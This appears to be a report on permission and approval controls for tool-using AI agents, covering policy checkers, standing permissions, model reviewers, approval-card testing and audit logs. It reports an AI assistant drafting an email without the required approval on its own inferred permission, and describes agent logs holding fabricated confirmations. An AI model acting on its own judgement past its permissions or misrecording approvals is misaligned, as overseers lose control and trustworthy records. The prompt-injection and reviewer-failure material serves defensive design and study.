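The language model doesn't decide whether a change is wider or narrower. An SMT solver, a program that checks logical conditions, compares the old rules P with the proposed rules P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, a change takes effect automatically only when

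A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new rules allow nothing the old ones didn't.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on the AgentDojo tasks, using GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the rules. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed its ordinary tasks about as well as before. These runs simulated a careless user who approved every request for wider permissions. With only the initial rules, 2.5% of attacks succeeded, so most of the protection came from rules written before the agent had read anything an attacker could influence. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

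The test also supports rules that consider a tool call's arguments. A simpler defence, which chose the tools for each task and ignored their arguments, let more attacks through and prevented more legitimate work.

Only 6% of rule updates widened the permissions, so a reviewer would see few prompts. But each prompt is harder to judge than a single call, because the reviewer has to consider every call the wider rule would allow. The solver can show that a rule is wider but not that the user needs it. It also doesn't check the initial rules against the user's intentions, so an ambiguous request can produce rules that are too broad from the start.

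### What current systems and products offer

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 systems that let individual users control an agent's permissions, most of them research proposals. It assesses whether each system requires little work from the user, defines its rules precisely, and enforces them without depending on a model's judgement. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

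They also tried five commercial products in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. These mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that users could barely see or control. Codex had a clear setting for its reviewer, off by default, but the setting applied to every tool in the session.

A tool set to require approval may still run without it. Michael and Roesner saw Claude create an email draft without asking, although the tool was set to "Needs approval". The request was tagged `approvalRequired: false`, and Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from the user's prompt. The researchers had no access to the products' internal code, and these products change quickly, but the case is a reason for teams to test what a permission setting does.

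Products can combine four approaches, each with a different way to fail.

| Approach | Who decides, and when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each call | The user, just before the call runs | People tire and approve by habit |
| Standing permission | The user, once for a series of calls | Later calls may differ from the one the user saw |
| User-written policy | The user, before the agent starts | People find it hard to settle unknown cases |
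| Model reviewer | A language model, just before the call runs | It may misjudge what the user agreed to |

### Giving a standing permission limits

Choosing "always allow" usually permits a tool to run with any arguments, so a user who allows a file search in a sales folder may also have allowed searches of their entire home directory. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that attaches limits to such permissions. When the agent first searches for prices, the user can allow searches of one file or of the folder `/project/sales/`. If the agent later tries to search `/home/`, ConLeash prompts the user again. An email permission limits the attachments and the recipient together, so approval to send a brochure to a customer doesn't extend to other files.

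On 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, ConLeash let 98.3% of the harmless calls run without prompting the user and caught 99.4% of the calls that went beyond what the user had allowed. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls. A language model translates each call into the categories that ConLeash compares, so a wrong translation can make a call appear to be within the user's limits when it is not.

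In one study, 16 participants granted limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted tool-wide ones in the ordinary interface. That should reduce the number of prompts, but it also means more calls run unseen, so the limits have to be right.

A standing permission needs to state what stays fixed, what may vary, and when it ends. Two examples show what this could look like.

| | Weekly log clean-up with `delete_records` | Weekly report with `send_email` |
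|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The server, `table="temporary_logs"`, `cascade=false`, `backup=true` | The account, one colleague in `to`, nobody in `bcc` |
| May vary within a limit | The date in `filter`, which must be at least 30 days ago, with up to 500 rows per call | One attachment from `reports/weekly` and up to 1,000 characters in `body` |
| Total allowed | 2,000 rows | 12 messages |
| Ends | After 30 days | After 90 days |

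The marks from the schema help show which arguments can vary. Targets, recipients, access rights and irreversibility switches normally stay fixed, while amounts and breadth can vary up to a limit. Executable text shouldn't vary freely, so the clean-up permission fixes the form of the filter and leaves only the date open. An agent could still copy private data into the message body, which may be tolerable when the recipient is a colleague but not when the message leaves the company.

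Both permissions should also end when the tool's definition changes, because a new argument could change what the call does. Users need a list of their active permissions and a way to revoke them that also works in old conversations. Michael and Roesner found that reopening an old Claude Cowork session restored its access to files, and they found no way to revoke that access within the app.

NVIDIA wants separate approval each time an agent takes an action that breaks its isolation, such as connecting to an outside address. It writes that "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control". The objection is strong for network access, because each connection to the same address can carry different data. But NVIDIA also recommends narrow lists of permitted addresses to reduce approval fatigue. Its position allows limits that an administrator has set in advance, but not treating one approval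 as open-ended permission.

### When users write the rules themselves

A policy written in advance could spare users many decisions, but only if they are willing to make those decisions early, and most people in Yan's 113-person experiment were not. One group approved every action, and another saw only the actions that a model had referred to them. People in the third group wrote their own rules and could set each of four categories, such as deleting or reading private information, to "allow", "ask" or "never".

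| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts for 18 actions | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when the participant saw a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including writing the rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they left most decisions for later. When the prompts arrived, the people who had written rules were more likely than the other groups to approve each of the seven excessive actions, which included reading private messages and buying an airport lounge pass.

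The experiment doesn't establish why. People may have felt that their rules already covered the danger, or read "ask" as a sign that an action was generally acceptable. The comparison of approval rates is also imperfect, since the rule-writers saw prompts only for categories they had set to "ask".

The rule-writing group's blocking rate was reliably lower than that of the group that approved every action, even after a correction for multiple comparisons. The gap of 14.5 percentage points between the rule-writing group and the group with a model reviewer was not reliable after the correction. All late recruits joined the rule-writing group, which weakens the random assignment, but the results were similar without them.

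Broad categories were part of the problem. A "never delete" rule would block useful deletions as well as harmful ones, and the "never" rules did block 11 actions that the task required. But 23 of 35 participants also chose "ask" for private information, where "never" would have blocked both excessive actions and no useful ones, though they couldn't have known this beforehand.

Yan suggests that a product could learn from a user's repeated decisions and propose a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones. This is more promising than asking for broad rules at the start, because the user can judge real examples. The proposal should list the past calls that the rule would have covered, so that the user can notice if a run of careless approvals is about to become a permission.

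### Letting a model review the calls

A model reviewer doesn't get tired and, unlike a fixed rule, it can consider what the user asked for. In August 2026, Anthropic made one the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or the tools' output, which might contain planted instructions. If the reviewer blocks a call, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person decides instead.

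In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by the company's own employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it could treat "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as consent to overwrite the project's history.

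In a later comparison, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the model blocked 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands the model let through, so adding their review to the model's would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

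These results come from a company assessing its own product. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so a bad approval would have done them less harm. Clearly dangerous commands should also be the easiest for a model to detect. The results are weaker evidence about a call that is technically ordinary but deletes the wrong customers' records, because only the user may know what "old records" meant.

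A model reviewer that passes difficult calls to a person still depends on that person's judgment. In Yan's experiment, the model referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. Models also need to be shown the actual call. In the fifteen-model test, they refused much more often once they could see it.

### Combining the checks

The approaches work best in a fixed order, because each one can remove calls that the next would handle badly.

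1. Refuse calls that nobody should approve. NVIDIA includes changes to the agent's own configuration files here, since these could switch off the other checks.
2. Run calls that a tested argument rule or an unexpired standing permission covers.
3. Have a model review the rest. It may refuse any call, but it may not approve one that sends data to a new recipient, spends more than a set amount, or destroys something without a backup.
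4. Show the remaining calls to a person on a full approval card.

The restriction in the third step keeps a person involved where misreading consent would be hardest to repair. Anthropic likewise recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A team could let the model approve more calls after measuring how well both the model and its own reviewers judge realistic ones.

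When an agent works overnight, nobody is there to approve its calls. In tests by Yao and colleagues, Codex CLI refused the deletion when no user was present. Crush, another coding agent, has code that approves calls automatically in that situation. The host should refuse a destructive call or hold it until morning, and let the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

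## Testing an approval screen and its reviewers

Before a team relies on human approval, it needs to test both the approval screen and the people who use it. A program can check in a few minutes what the screen displays, but testing whether reviewers make good decisions with it takes longer and requires some statistics.

### A release test for the card

The test needs a stand-in server that offers the same tools as the real one but only records the calls it receives. A test program passes prepared calls to the host as if the model had issued them, because a real model might change a value. Each argument gets a value that appears nowhere else, such as `zq17-table`, so that the program can search the card for it.

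| Case | What the program sends | The card passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value | `table="zq17-table"` | `zq17-table` appears beside `table` |
| Long value | A filter of 3,000 characters with markers at the start, middle and end | The outer markers and the length are visible, and one click reveals the rest |
| Nested value | A marker three levels down inside another argument | The marker appears with the names of the arguments around it |
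| Empty value | `filter=""` | The card shows empty text and differs from the card for a missing filter |
| Missing value | No `filter` | The card shows the default and its effect, such as "not given, so all rows" |
| Flag | `backup=true`, then `backup=false` | The value beside `backup` changes |
| Secret | A dummy password from the host's store | The card identifies the password but hides its characters |
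| Unlisted argument | An argument that is not in the schema | The host rejects the call, or the card shows the argument |

The program should run every applicable case for each of a tool's arguments. It must read only the card, at the moment the buttons first accept a click. The faulty Cursor versions showed arguments once the call had run, so a program that searched the whole conversation afterwards could have passed those versions. Testers can check whether a person can approve before the values have loaded by pressing Enter as soon as the card opens, over a deliberately slow connection.

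Text can be present in the program's data but invisible to a reader, for example if it runs off the edge of a panel. The test therefore also needs screenshots taken on the smallest supported phone and with enlarged text, and a person should look through them.

For each approved call, the program compares the values on the card, the call the host stored as approved, and the call the stand-in server received. Every argument should match, including any defaults and values the host added. The program then refuses one card, lets another expire, and changes `backup` after approving a third. The server should receive no call in these three cases, and only one call if the program tries to use the same approval twice.

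The team should repeat the test after every change to the interface, even one that seems unrelated to approvals, because Cursor's fault came from a change to how the editor displays tool calls. It should also repeat the test after adding new tool definitions. The simplest way to do this is to run the test with every build and block the release if a case fails.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose that 300 test calls produce no failures. If the calls are independent and the card's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

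p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

The usual shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of tests. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when nobody in a trial has a suspected side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula that also works for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the bound for the same 300 calls is about 1.5%.

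At a failure rate of 1%, a host that displays 1,000 cards a day would still show ten faulty ones. If 3,000 test calls produce no failures, the upper bound on the rate falls to 0.1%, and a program can easily run that many.

Making the test calls independent is harder than running many of them. A card that drops `cascade` will drop it every time, and one that shows it correctly will probably keep showing it, so 300 copies of one call prove little more than a single copy. The bound applies if the team draws the 300 calls at random from those the host handles, such as last month's log, and it covers only calls of that kind.

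A random sample can miss a rare fault. If one call in 200 has nested arguments and the card always drops them, the chance that 300 random calls include no such call is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. A team therefore needs both the cases in the table, to find faults of this sort, and the random sample, to estimate how often ordinary calls fail.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises readers to ask how thorough the search for harm was. The same question applies to tests of an approval card, because a test program that can't tell a visible value from a hidden one will report no failures even when the card hides an argument. The team can check the program by deliberately removing an argument from the card and seeing whether the test fails.

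### A thousand calls, ten of them harmful

Once the card passes, the team can test the people who use it. It should always report the unsafe and legitimate approval rates together.

People often catch more harmful items by rejecting more harmless ones too. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, a study of email fraud, participants discarded 66% of fraudulent messages and 22% of genuine ones. Those who were better at recognising fraud tended to be worse at recognising genuine mail, though the correlation was modest (r = −0.29).

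The effect of the two rates depends on how common harmful calls are. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, 10 of them harmful, and reviewers behave as they did in the four-card study by Hossain and colleagues.

| | Short description | Exact arguments | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls approved, of 10 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Harmless calls refused, of 990 | 82 | 99 | 990 |
| Share of refusals that stop a harmful call | 5% | 5% | 1% |

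Reviewers who see the exact arguments stop about one more harmful call, but they also wrongly refuse 17 more harmless ones. On these figures, showing the exact arguments is worthwhile if a harmful call does more than about 14 times as much harm as a wrongly refused one. The difference is easily that large when the harmful call deletes a customer table and the refused one only has to be explained and tried again.

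However, the 17 is very uncertain. It comes from a difference of two approvals in 120, and a simple 95% interval runs from about 56 fewer refusals to 89 more.

With either card, about 19 of every 20 refusals in this example block a harmless call. Reviewers who keep finding that their refusals were unnecessary may well become more willing to approve calls.

### Why a half-harmful test may mislead

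Half of the requests in that study were harmful, compared with 1% in the example. Hossain and colleagues warn that professional reviewers who rarely see violations may behave differently, and research on searching for rare things suggests they may miss a larger share of them. In one simulated baggage-screening task, described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed.

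*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that no target was there. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals did not reliably differ from novices in this respect.

Signal detection theory gives a way to estimate what this could do to approvals. It measures the ability to tell harmful calls from harmless ones as

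d′ = z(share of harmful calls refused) − z(share of harmless calls refused),

where z converts a share into a position on a normal curve. With exact arguments, reviewers refused 56.7% of harmful calls and 10% of harmless ones, so d′ = 0.17 − (−1.28) = 1.45. Now assume that rare harm leaves d′ unchanged but makes reviewers so reluctant to refuse that they refuse only 2% of harmless calls. Since z(0.02) is −2.05, z for harmful calls is 1.45 − 2.05 = −0.60, which corresponds to refusing 27% of them.

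In the example, reviewers would then approve about 7.3 of the 10 harmful calls instead of 4.3, and refuse 20 harmless calls instead of 99. Under the same assumption, they would approve 7.9 harmful calls with the short description, so exact arguments would lose most of their advantage.

The 2% is only an illustration, and reading an approval card differs from looking for a knife in an X-ray. Caruso and colleagues also found that smaller studies reported larger effects, so the published average may be too high. The shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, which reviewers of tool calls seldom do. Still, the likely direction of the shift is clear enough that an unsafe approval rate from a test in which half the calls are harmful is not a sound forecast for daily work.

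Asking several people to vote may not help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images contained one, individuals missed 51.1% of those images on average, and majority votes of seven people missed even more. A majority vote amplifies the more common answer, so it increases misses when the typical person misses more than half the targets.

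With the short-description card, if three independent reviewers each refuse a harmful call with probability 0.45, a majority refuses it with probability 0.43. Requiring all three to approve would let 17% of harmful calls through, but it would also block 23% of harmless ones. The 17% is optimistic because real reviewers who see the same poor card will tend to make the same mistakes.

### How many decisions a comparison needs

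A team that wants to know whether its new card works better than the old one needs more data than most would guess. The usual formula for the number of harmful decisions in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a fall in the unsafe approval rate from 55.0% to 43.3%, n is about 284 per group, whereas Hossain and colleagues had 120.

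The formula assumes independent decisions. If each person makes m harmful decisions, the required n increases by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the same correction used for the study's intervals. With ρ again at an illustrative 0.2, n grows quickly with m.

| Harmful decisions per person | Harmful decisions per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 284 | 284 |
| 6 | 568 | 95 |
| 12 | 909 | 76 |
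| 24 | 1,590 | 67 |

Longer sessions soon stop saving people. Even with an unlimited number of decisions each, a group would need about 57.

The test also needs enough harmless calls. Showing that the legitimate approval rate has fallen by no more than five points takes about 405 harmless decisions per group if the true rate is 91% with both cards, again before the correction for repeated decisions. (This calculation uses a one-sided 5% test with the same 80% chance of success.)

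The study takes longer when harmful calls are realistically rare. At a rate of 1%, each of the 95 people has to review 600 cards to see six harmful calls, which takes almost four hours at the median speed for exact arguments. At 5%, each person reviews 120 cards in about 47 minutes. The 5% version is a reasonable compromise for a large vendor, and spreading it over several days would make it more like real work.

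Most companies can't recruit 190 reviewers, but they can have each reviewer use both cards on different calls, in random order, which removes much of the variation between people. They can also ask simple questions after each card, such as which rows the call will delete and whether a copy will exist. If four of ten reviewers are wrong about the copy, that is enough to show that the card needs work, without a statistical test.

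### Test cards during ordinary work

A team can also measure reviewers on the job by mixing prepared harmful calls, which can't run, in with the real ones. Many countries require something similar at airports. Screening machines there add false images of weapons to the scans of passengers' bags, display a message afterwards that the image was a test, and record the result. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain.

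Such tests may improve detection as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding displays with a known T, followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the real Ts, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the added displays contained it.

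This suggests varying the kind of harm in test approval cards, for example with an extra recipient, a missing filter or `backup=false`. A reviewer whose test cards all have strange recipients may get no better at noticing a missing backup.

Becker and colleagues added 50 test displays to 250 real ones. At that rate, reviewers would see one test card for every five real cards, a heavy burden on people who already see too many. It is unknown whether far fewer would help. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. Measuring reviewers is therefore a safer reason to use test cards than improving their performance.

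The test should be repeated regularly, because reviewers change. Yu and colleagues found that, among people who had reviewed code from more than one agent, average approval rates rose by 9 to 10 points over time for each of three agents. This fits a change in the reviewers better than an improvement in one agent's code, although the overlap between agents was too small for a firm conclusion.

### What the audit record keeps

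When a deletion goes wrong, the company has to find out whether the reviewer saw the dangerous argument and approved it, never saw it, or approved a different call. An ordinary log of tool calls doesn't show which of these happened. In the faulty Cursor versions, for example, a log could have contained a query's full SQL even though no reviewer could read it. The record therefore needs four parts.

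| Part | What to keep for `delete_records` |
|---|---|
| The full call | All arguments, the defaults that applied, the connection, and the version of the tool's definition |
| The card as shown | The displayed text, the sections that were closed, those the reviewer opened, and the version of the interface |
| The decision | The person, the answer, the times at which the card appeared and the person answered, and any standing permission used |
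| What ran | The arguments the server received, the result, the number of rows deleted, and the location of the backup |

The host should save the displayed text, because a card rebuilt later from the arguments would use the current interface code, which may no longer have the fault that misled the reviewer. The four parts need a shared identifier. If a standing permission or a rule allowed the call, the record should include that permission or rule instead of a card.

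Who writes the record also matters. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) discusses claims such as "a person approves every external email". Such a claim can be checked only if it specifies the policy, the actions and period covered, the records and their writers, and the rule for reaching a verdict. If the approval log is complete, one email without an approval disproves the claim. Supporting the claim requires evidence that the records captured every email, and a missing record can make it impossible to decide whether the claim is true.

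In Zhao's invented example, an agent sends a document to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation under a user's name, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment. The log entry proves only that the agent's interface recorded a confirmation.

Protecting a log against later changes doesn't make it complete. Each entry in a hash chain includes a fingerprint of the previous entry, which exposes edits when someone outside holds a copy of a fingerprint. Zhao cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over a log kept by the agent's own software detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28. The database can keep the outside record for `delete_records`. The company then checks that every deletion in the database has an approval and that every approved call has a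 matching result.

A complete log is also a privacy risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that it may hold personal data and details of access credentials, which makes it attractive to attackers. The host can mask secrets and log only a fingerprint of a long attachment, provided that somebody keeps the original for as long as a dispute is likely. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests separate views of the log, so that a customer affected by a deletion sees only the part about them.

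### Guidance from standards bodies

Official guidance covers parts of this list. AIMS, a working draft on agent authorization from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, sets out seven minimum audit fields. Zhao notes that these fields include the requested action but omit the arguments that determine its effect, such as a recipient. In its guidance on agents, OWASP, a software security non-profit, does ask developers to log those arguments.

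Two individual IETF proposals address other gaps. According to one, an IETF draft on agent authorization lists what to log but defines no signed record of the decision. The other describes records that connect the user's intent, the authorization and the execution, including when an agent asks a person for approval.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. The recommended records do not include the approval card as the reviewer saw it. Draft documentation templates from NIST, the US standards agency, leave the documentation of whole AI systems for later work, so according to Zhao they also have no defined field for an approval step.

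Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing these systems can understand the systems' limits and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Whether they cover an agent depends on its use. Two logging standards that could add detail, ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, were awaiting final approval in September 2026.
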